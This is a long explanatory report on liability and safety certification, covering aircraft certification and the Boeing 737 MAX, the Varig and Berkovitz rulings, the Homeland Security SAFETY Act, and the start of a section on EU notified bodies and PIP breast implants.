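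Congress hoped the Act would revive a shrinking industry. American manufacturers had shipped nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production after the Act passed, and the industry's shipments had roughly tripled by 2000. A strong economy probably contributed to the increase, and output remained far below its 1978 level.

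Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how the chance of an accident changed when older planes lost liability coverage. They found that it fell. They also found evidence that owners and pilots took more care, which they attributed to the loss of a possible claim against the manufacturer.

This is a counterexample to the idea that shielding manufacturers from liability always reduces safety. However, the manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane made most of the design decisions long ago, while the pilot still decides whether to fly at night or in bad weather. Immunity for a new design could have a very different effect, because the manufacturer can still change the design.

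### Suing the government over a certificate

A victim who cannot recover damages from the manufacturer might try to sue the agency that certified the product. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits against the United States for negligence by its employees but excludes claims based on a "discretionary function". The U.S. Supreme Court applied that exception to aircraft certification in *Varig*.

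In July 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots managed to land, but 124 of the 135 people on board died from smoke or toxic gases. The airline and victims' families said the fire had started in a bin for used towels. Federal rules required such bins to be fire-resistant and able to contain a fire, and the claimants alleged that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified a plane that did not comply.

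The Court decided the case together with one about a small air taxi whose petrol-burning cabin heater had caused a fire in flight. Four people had died. The owner had relied partly on the government's certificate for the heater when he bought the plane. A trial court found that the installation broke FAA rules and that the government had been negligent in approving it.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both claims. Nothing in the records showed that a government inspector had examined either the bin or the heater. The Court said the FAA had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it". It reasoned that an agency with limited staff has to decide how much to check and how far to trust each manufacturer, and that Congress did not want judges to second-guess these policy decisions in damages suits.

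Under the ruling in *United States v. Varig*, the government can approve a product without looking at the part that later kills someone, and owe the victim nothing. Rice (1985) criticised the opinion for adding to the confusion about negligent inspections. In *Proctor v. United States*, a trial court read the ruling as protecting the entire certification process from liability.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court limited that protection. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he received Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, in 1979. He caught polio from it and became almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required safety data, and had later released a batch that it knew did not meet the standards.

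The Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything a regulator did. An official has no discretion when a statute, regulation or policy requires a specific step, so the family could sue if the agency had issued the licence without the required data. It could also sue if agency policy required officials to test every batch and block those that failed. The Court decided only whether the case could continue, and the family had not yet proved its allegations.

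The Court left open whether the family could sue if officials had examined the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it met the standards. That would depend on whether the assessment required policy judgement or only applied scientific criteria. An agency therefore runs less risk of liability if its rules leave it free to decide what to check. Stricter rules for examiners would give victims a better chance of compensation, but an agency might be reluctant to adopt them for that reason.

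When the law shields a manufacturer, the loss usually stays with the victim rather than passing to the state. Suppose an original design flaw in a 25-year-old private plane injures a passenger. The 1994 Act bars a suit against the manufacturer unless the firm misled the FAA, and *Varig* bars a suit against the agency for merely failing to notice the flaw. The passenger may have a claim against a careless pilot or mechanic. If neither was at fault, the passenger has to rely on insurance or bear the cost alone.

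## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Boeing employees made many of the findings the FAA relied on when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Key FAA engineers had approved the plane without knowing how powerful that software had become.

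### How a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection required for a certificate to qualified people outside the government. For decades the agency mostly appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers and supervised them directly. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company run a unit of such people and choose its members. Boeing has had an ODA unit since 2009.

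Unit members legally represent the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them. If Boeing's designers analyse what happens when a hydraulic pump fails, for example, a unit member might decide whether the analysis meets the FAA's rule. The FAA can reserve any of these decisions for its own engineers, and it audits the unit's work on the rest.

The FAA delegates mainly because it has too few engineers to do all the certification work itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office assigned two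 technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of a design meets the rules. At first the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the plans for the MAX, which the panel thought was unusual. The FAA delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS that it had originally kept for itself. By the end, it had given Boeing the authority to give final approval to all the certification tasks, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

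### Why the MAX needed MCAS

Boeing based the MAX on the 737 that the FAA first certified in 1967. A manufacturer that updates an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the rules, but the FAA need not reassess the rest. Updating an approved aircraft is cheaper than certifying a new one, and it helped Boeing offer airlines a plane that their 737 pilots could fly with little extra training.

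The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled. In tight turns at high speed the nose rose too easily, so the plane might have failed the FAA's handling rules. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

In its first version, MCAS activated only if it detected both strong g-forces and a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It could move the stabilizer by up to about 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 revealed poor handling at low speed, as the plane approached a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight. Boeing dropped the g-force condition, because g-forces are weak in slow flight, and raised the stabilizer limit to about 2.5 degrees.

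After these changes, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If the pilot corrected the trim while the sensor was still giving a false reading, MCAS would activate again a few seconds later.

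### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a false MCAS activation within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move just over 1 degree in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. If the pilot took ten seconds to respond, MCAS would move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

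The assumed pilot response times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported them. In FAA studies, private pilots had sometimes taken many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study had found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

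Because it expected pilots to react quickly, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". It applied the intermediate rating, "hazardous", to a false activation during extreme manoeuvres. A hazardous failure may have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing counted a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so MCAS itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000:

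10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard in the industry. It also questioned a test of how the plane handled with its stabilizer out of position. Boeing had assumed the stabilizer would move at 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds, or 0.6 degrees in total. At the MCAS rate, it would have moved about 0.8 degrees in that time.

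### What the FAA's engineers knew

In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. House investigators found that a member of Boeing's ODA unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, had agreed to this.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the timeline showed that Boeing had at first indicated that the MCAS software would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail. When Boeing made the software more powerful in 2016, it did not send the FAA documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about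 the change, but key certification engineers did not. Several of those engineers first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

Even an engineer who read the whole file could easily have missed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revised from papers for the previous 737. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to include low-speed flight. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and it arrived too late to influence the design. The panel thought the agency's technical staff would probably have asked for a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer if they had fully understood MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

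### What pilots knew

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to qualify for the MAX through a computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the old and new models. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that decided on training agreed, believing that MCAS operated only in extreme high-speed turns, and did not require simulator sessions.

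That November, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed. He told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not correct the FAA's mistake. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the company was making him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia saved their plane this way after a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea.

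The FAA then ordered airlines to add instructions for handling an uncontrolled stabilizer to the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had the power to ground the plane but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other major regulators had already done so.

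### How far delegation was to blame

Engineers who design a system usually understand it better than the regulator does, and they far outnumber the regulator's engineers. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on View from the Wing, a travel blog that favours delegation, gives figures of about 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Most other aviation authorities also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

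Flying also became extremely safe under this system. In the five years before the panel's report, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a U.S. airline in more than ten years. Better engines, training and cockpit warnings contributed to the long decline in accidents, so we can't credit much of it to delegation, but delegation clearly didn't prevent a very good safety record.

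The case against delegation is that unit members depend on the manufacturer for their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Members usually had to try to resolve concerns inside the unit before contacting the FAA. House investigators also found that a unit member knew Boeing was delivering planes with a broken alert but did not tell the FAA. The alert should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

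The FAA delegated certification of MCAS, a critical system, before its own engineers understood it. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the FAA's flight-test staff already knew that MCAS had become more powerful, so the agency would also have needed to share information better internally.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's Democratic staff argued in their report that the crashes of two compliant aircraft proved that the rules needed repair, and they also blamed Boeing for concealing information. Both criticisms can be right, because the process relied on Boeing to point out what was new or dangerous, and Boeing had commercial reasons to play it down.

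### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the government would drop the charge after three years if the company paid the agreed sums and improved its compliance programme.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. That May, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for further payments. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he did not accept that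 dismissal was in the public interest.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Spending on compliance, safety and quality | No set amount | $455 million |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

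About 70% of the 2021 total was compensation for airlines, which Boeing had already set aside in its accounts. Prosecutors based the original fine on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, and chose the bottom of the permitted range. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a firm that expects to escape detection even occasionally would still profit from the fraud. Four years later, the second payment doubled the fine.

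Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle civil charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

### What the families recovered

In November 2021, Boeing accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight and agreed not to blame the airline or the pilots. In return, the families who joined the agreement gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The trials that followed were therefore about how much Boeing owed, and the families did not have to prove that MCAS was defective.

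Boeing settled most of the claims confidentially, but three Ethiopian Airlines cases have ended in jury verdicts. In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations environmental worker. In May 2026 the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo won $21 million for what she experienced on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for their grief, according to KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026). Their lawyers planned to appeal the dismissal of punitive claims against Boeing executives and suppliers.

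In the third verdict, in August, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court for the first time (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash remained after the Ryan verdict, according to Newsbeast's Greek report *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια*. Boeing had settled the last Lion Air suit in February.

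The Lion Air families were in a weaker position because that plane crashed at sea. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Death on the High Seas Act did not entitle them to a jury. The Act also bars punitive damages and compensation for passengers' suffering before death, which was the largest part of the Stumo award.

Not everyone who sued Boeing won. The Polish airline LOT claimed that Boeing had misled it about the MAX and originally sought $250 million for income lost during the grounding. A Seattle jury found Boeing not liable in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026).

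### Whether certification reduced what Boeing paid

There is little sign that certification protected Boeing from liability. The MAX's type certificate did not stop families from suing under state law, and *Sikkelee* had already weakened the argument that it should. Boeing could have shown juries the certificate as evidence that it had taken care, but the families could have answered with Boeing's admission that its employees had deceived the FAA. Boeing conceded liability instead. This kept evidence about its conduct largely out of the damages trials and ended most of the punitive claims, so it may have saved the company a lot of money. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Boeing paid in total.

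Government review increased Boeing's liability in one respect, because the criminal charge depended on Boeing having deceived the FAA during its review of the plane. The immunity that the Supreme Court recognised in *Varig* largely protected the FAA itself from suits over its part in the certification.

The grounding cost Boeing far more than the criminal case. In January 2020, with the MAX still out of service, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and the expense of slower production. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit it to one activation for each high reading, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. The FAA could have required all these changes in 2016 at a small fraction of the cost.

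Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that during this second review, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical information, including any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and can face civil penalties for knowingly withholding it. The FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. If this rule had applied to the MAX, the agency itself would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

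The Act also made ODA units more independent of the companies that employ them. The FAA must approve new unit members, who have a right to contact the agency directly, and managers may not interfere with their work. Whistleblower protection now covers employees of aircraft manufacturers. The Act required large manufacturers to adopt formal systems for finding and managing hazards, and required the FAA to reconsider how it reviews updated versions of old designs. It did not protect manufacturers from lawsuits in return for closer review.

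The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for organising cockpit alerts, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by that deadline. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

Reform also depended on how the FAA used its new powers. In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify the next serious problem at Boeing's unit. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. In the response published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the Act without delay.

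### After the door-plug accident

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and had not put back four bolts that held it in place. This was a production failure, unlike the MCAS fault, which was in the approved design.

The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month and spent six weeks auditing Boeing. The company failed 33 of the 89 checks on its production of the plane, according to The New York Times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general made 16 more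 recommendations, after finding that the FAA did not oversee production well enough to identify and resolve problems.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 Act found that a reorganisation of Boeing's ODA unit had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against unit members, since managers could still influence members' pay. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. Among other things, it alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the plane did not comply with the standards. The member's refusal shows that the system can work under pressure, but the proposed fine was very small for a company of Boeing's size.

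### Delegation in 2026

Boeing has kept its ODA unit throughout, but the FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished plane, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return some of this authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and that the decision on the 787 relied on only three inspections.

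The FAA's next attempt at delegation was better tested. The agency renewed the Boeing unit's authority for three years in May 2025, and from that September FAA and Boeing inspectors issued certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that their findings about production quality over eight months were comparable. Boeing has issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes since 20 July 2026, while the FAA continues to inspect and audit Boeing's factories.

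Because both groups examined planes from the same factories, similar findings are reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them, and they may become less strict once the comparison ends. The trial also tested only whether finished planes matched their approved design. Both planes that crashed because of MCAS could have passed that inspection, since the dangerous software was part of the design the FAA had certified.

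## The SAFETY Act, under which firms apply for review to limit liability

An American firm that sells baggage scanners or stadium security can ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review them under the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act, which Congress passed in November 2002. Review is voluntary, but many firms apply because approval limits what they would owe after a terrorist attack. Some safe harbours proposed for AI developers would work in a similar way.

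### Why sellers wanted protection

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a firm that sold bomb detectors could face lawsuits if one of them missed a bomb. A sale might bring in a few thousand dollars, while the claims could run to billions. Families of the victims were already suing airlines and airport security firms. Within two weeks of the attacks, Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage, but that law did not protect firms selling equipment to prevent future attacks.

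Insurance was only a partial solution. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) explained that insurers were still reassessing terrorism risk, and that a single insurer might have too few customers to spread the risk of a huge attack. The department concluded that fear of liability was keeping useful products off the market.

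A broken pacemaker lead injures the patient directly, but when a scanner misses a bomb, the bomber causes the harm, and the victims are often no worse off than if there had been no scanner. Making the seller pay for the whole attack could discourage it from selling a scanner that would stop some bombs. But a poor scanner can still make people less safe, because a stadium that trusts it may hire fewer guards or pass over a better machine.

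### What a firm submits and who tests the product

An applicant can consult the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) confidentially before applying. The application includes a description of the product, evidence that it works, and details of the applicant's insurance. DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application takes 80 hours for designation, the basic award, and another 40 for certification, the higher one. At the department's assumed wage of $100 an hour, applying for both would cost $12,000, not counting any tests.

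DHS has 30 days to check that the application is complete, then 90 more to approve it, refuse it or ask for more information. It can take another 45 days without giving a reason. The firm has no right of appeal, but a refusal does not stop it from selling the product.

The firm applying, or a laboratory it hires, usually supplies the test results. DHS may run its own studies, question the firm or consult outside experts, but the rule does not require it to. The firm must certify, under penalty of perjury, that its factual information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. Estimates, such as the number of casualties a product might prevent, need only be made in good faith.

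Some of the criteria for designation concern the product's quality. DHS considers whether the federal government has used it, what scientific studies have found, how effective it would be against terrorism and whether it is ready to deploy. Others concern the seller's need for protection, such as how large its liability could be and how likely it is to keep the product off the market without that protection. DHS can weigh the criteria as it likes, and can approve a product that fails one or more of them.

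A seller can also argue that its product is substantially equivalent to one that DHS has already designated. This resembles 510(k) clearance for medical devices, and in both cases the new product may share the faults of the old one. For some standardised products, DHS issues a "block" award and does no further technical analysis of each seller's version. DHS can also protect a prototype during field trials, normally for up to three years, but can withdraw that protection at any time.

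An ordinary award lasts five to eight years, and products sold in that period keep their protection indefinitely. Under an interim rule, a significant change to a product could have ended the protection automatically. Sellers objected that a victim's lawyer might later cite a routine change to argue that protection had ended, and DHS relaxed the rule. A seller must now report a change only if it takes the product outside the description in the award. If DHS does not respond within 60 days, the changed product is covered. Makers of approved medical devices, by contrast, generally need permission for changes that affect safety.

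### Designation and certification

Designation caps the seller's liability for an attack at the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. DHS sets the amount case by case, but it cannot require more coverage than the seller can reasonably buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. The cap applies even if the seller lets its insurance lapse.

The U.S. Code's *Litigation management* section further restricts what victims can recover:

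- The court cannot award punitive damages, or interest for the period before judgment.
- Only victims with physical injuries can recover for pain, distress and similar losses, and the seller pays only its own share of these.
- Each victim's award falls by the amount of any insurance or government benefits that the victim is entitled to because of the attack.

Victims must sue in federal court. DHS reads the Act as allowing suits over the product's performance only against the seller, which would protect the stadium that bought the scanner and the suppliers that made its parts. These rules cover only claims connected with an act of terrorism, so they do not apply if a scanner injures someone in ordinary use.

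Before certifying a product, DHS must also conduct a "comprehensive review" of its design to decide whether it will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller must provide safety and hazard analyses. If DHS certifies the product, courts must presume that the seller has the government contractor defence.

### The government contractor defence

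That defence comes from a lawsuit over a 1983 helicopter crash off the Virginia coast. David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

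Justice Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design involves the kind of policy judgement that shielded the government from suit in *Varig*. If contractors had to pay for the government's choices, they would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway. He included the duty to warn because contractors might otherwise have a reason to conceal dangers. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had repeatedly declined to give contractors such a defence.

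The SAFETY Act makes the government contractor defence much easier to obtain. The seller can write its own specifications and sell to private customers. The presumption that the defence applies fails only if the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to DHS. The department's rule makes this harder to prove than the Act does, because it requires clear and convincing evidence of deliberate intent to deceive. According to Inside Government Contracts (2015), later DHS guidance treats a valid certification as enough to satisfy *Boyle*, provided the product has had no unapproved material change.

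A certified seller that carelessly failed to mention a danger it knew about would keep its defence, whereas a military contractor would lose it under *Boyle*. The original justification for the defence is also weaker for certified sellers, since no government official chose their designs.

The Act expressly lets victims use a firm's deception of DHS reviewers against the firm, an advantage the patients in *Buckman* lacked. But DHS treats the whole application as confidential, so victims would probably need a court order to find out what the firm told the reviewers.

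### A $400 million loss

Suppose a bomb gets past a scanner and causes $400 million in losses. A court finds the scanner's design negligent and the seller responsible for the full amount. DHS had required the seller to carry $50 million of insurance.

| Seller's position | Seller or its insurer pays | Loss left to others |
|---|---|---|
| No award | $400 million, if it has the money | None |
| Designation | $50 million | $350 million |
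| Certification | Nothing | $400 million |
| Certification, but the victims prove fraud | $50 million | $350 million |

The last row follows from the Act's wording, which makes fraud an exception to the presumption but not to the cap. No court has confirmed that reading. The victims, their own insurers and public programmes would share the losses in the right-hand column. If the insurers and programmes paid $100 million, the remaining claims would still exceed the cap, so a designated seller would owe $50 million and victims would bear $250 million.

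The cap costs victims less if the seller is small. A firm with $150 million in assets and insurance could never have paid $400 million, so victims would lose $100 million because of the designation, not $350 million.

The same figures show why the Act could help or harm safety. If the chance of such a loss is 1%, an unprotected seller with enough assets faces an expected cost of $4 million, so a firm that hoped to earn $3 million from the scanner would not sell it. Under designation, the expected cost to the firm and its insurer falls to $500,000, and the sale becomes worthwhile.

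Suppose the seller could halve the risk by spending $1 million on a better detector. That would prevent $2 million in expected losses, but it would save a designated seller and its insurer only $250,000 and a certified seller nothing. The seller would have little reason to pay for the improvement unless DHS or its customers insisted on it.

### Applications and awards

DHS expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 19 full applications and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). The chairmen of three congressional committees complained of red tape. DHS approved six technologies by February 2005 and another 68 over roughly the next 14 months.

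Approvals then became routine. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved its 500th application in November 2011, Security Debrief reported, and a more recent DHS fact sheet puts the total above 1,200. DHS now expects about 130 applications for designation, 10 for certification and 60 for renewal each year. Its reviews have often been slow. In January 2022, more than half were past the legal time limit, though DHS has since reduced that share.

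The word "technology" in the Act covers services, software and security plans. The *Approved Technologies* list of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes an online course for security guards and an emergency messaging app, both approved in July 2026. In May, DHS approved the security programme of the Atlanta stadium that was about to host World Cup matches. More than 30 large arenas currently have liability protections under the Act.

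Sellers also use the awards in their advertising. LiveSafe (2019) called DHS's approval of its safety app "a major validation" and said that it set the company apart in the market. Customers may also value the award if they believe that buying from an approved seller protects them from lawsuits.

### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a country music festival below, killing 58 people that night. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival site. By MGM's count, more than 2,500 people sued the company or threatened to.

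In July 2018, MGM sued victims of the Las Vegas shooting. MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) reported more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada. MGM asked federal judges to declare that it owed them nothing, rather than to award it money, because its security contractor at the festival, Contemporary Services Corporation, held both SAFETY Act awards. MGM argued that victims could sue only the seller of an approved service, not the customer.

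DHS's reading of the Act supported that last step. The Act's wording is less helpful to MGM, because it requires the seller's insurance to cover customers "to the extent of their potential liability", which suggests that customers can be liable. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

MGM also had to show that the shooting was an act of terrorism. The FBI had not called it one, because the gunman had no clear motive, according to Fortune (2018). But the SAFETY Act's definition does not mention motive. It covers an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and uses weapons or other methods intended to cause mass injury. A mass shooting could easily fit that description, but the Secretary of Homeland Security has to determine that it does, and had not done so.

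Even with that determination, MGM would have had trouble with claims about its own hotel. Victims accused MGM of failing to notice that a guest was filling his suite with guns, but the contractor's job was to protect the festival. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, thought MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle" around the Act. He also called the dispute the Act's first test in 15 years.

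In October 2019, MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million without admitting liability, and its insurers paid most of it. No judge decided whether the Act protected a seller's customer or whether the shooting qualified as terrorism.

### Whether the review improved the products

No court appears to have applied either the cap or the contractor presumption after an attack. The strength of these protections is therefore unknown, although they may already have lowered sellers' insurance costs or discouraged some claims.

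Congress has mostly asked whether DHS was approving enough products. Nextgov's *Lawmakers debate anti-terrorism technology progress* (2006) reports that a senior DHS official told a House hearing that the department had cut the review period from 150 days to a maximum of 120 without lowering the quality of reviews. At another hearing, Clarke (2011), in *Unlocking the SAFETY Act's Potential to Promote Technology and Combat Terrorism*, described the Act as a promise to protect manufacturers if their products failed in an attack. Neither the GAO nor the DHS inspector general appears to have published an audit of how well approved products work.

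DHS prefers to settle doubts about a product during the application and generally does not attach conditions to an award. Some sellers may well improve a product to satisfy the reviewers. But DHS keeps applications secret and does not reveal which firms have applied, so outsiders cannot compare products before and after review or study the ones it refused.

This also makes it hard for buyers to judge what an award means. In May 2026, DHS approved an automated bag scanner from Evolv. Eighteen months earlier, the company had settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it made false claims about how well a different scanner detected weapons. The new scanner may work very well, but a school or stadium cannot read the evidence that persuaded DHS.

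In 2006 the department predicted that the Act would bring more products to market, though they might be less effective on average than those already on sale. It still tentatively expected the public to benefit, because it thought its rule struck a better balance between protecting consumers and developing new technology. Attacks are too rare to show whether it was right. Undercover attempts to carry weapons past approved and unapproved scanners would be a better test, particularly if the testers published the results.

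## Breast implants in Europe and the liability of the certifier

In the European Union, a private organisation called a notified body, rather than a government agency, certifies breast implants before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went bankrupt in 2010, after selling implants filled with unapproved silicone. Thousands of women then sued its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, and French courts have ordered TÜV to compensate many of them. American air crash victims have had no such success against the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has broad immunity for its work certifying aircraft.

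### How notified bodies work

A medical device needs a CE mark before a firm can sell it in the EU. Manufacturers of the simplest devices apply the mark themselves, but riskier devices first need a certificate from a notified body. These bodies are called "notified" because the member state that appoints one notifies the European Commission and the other member states. A manufacturer can hire a notified body from another country, as PIP did, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

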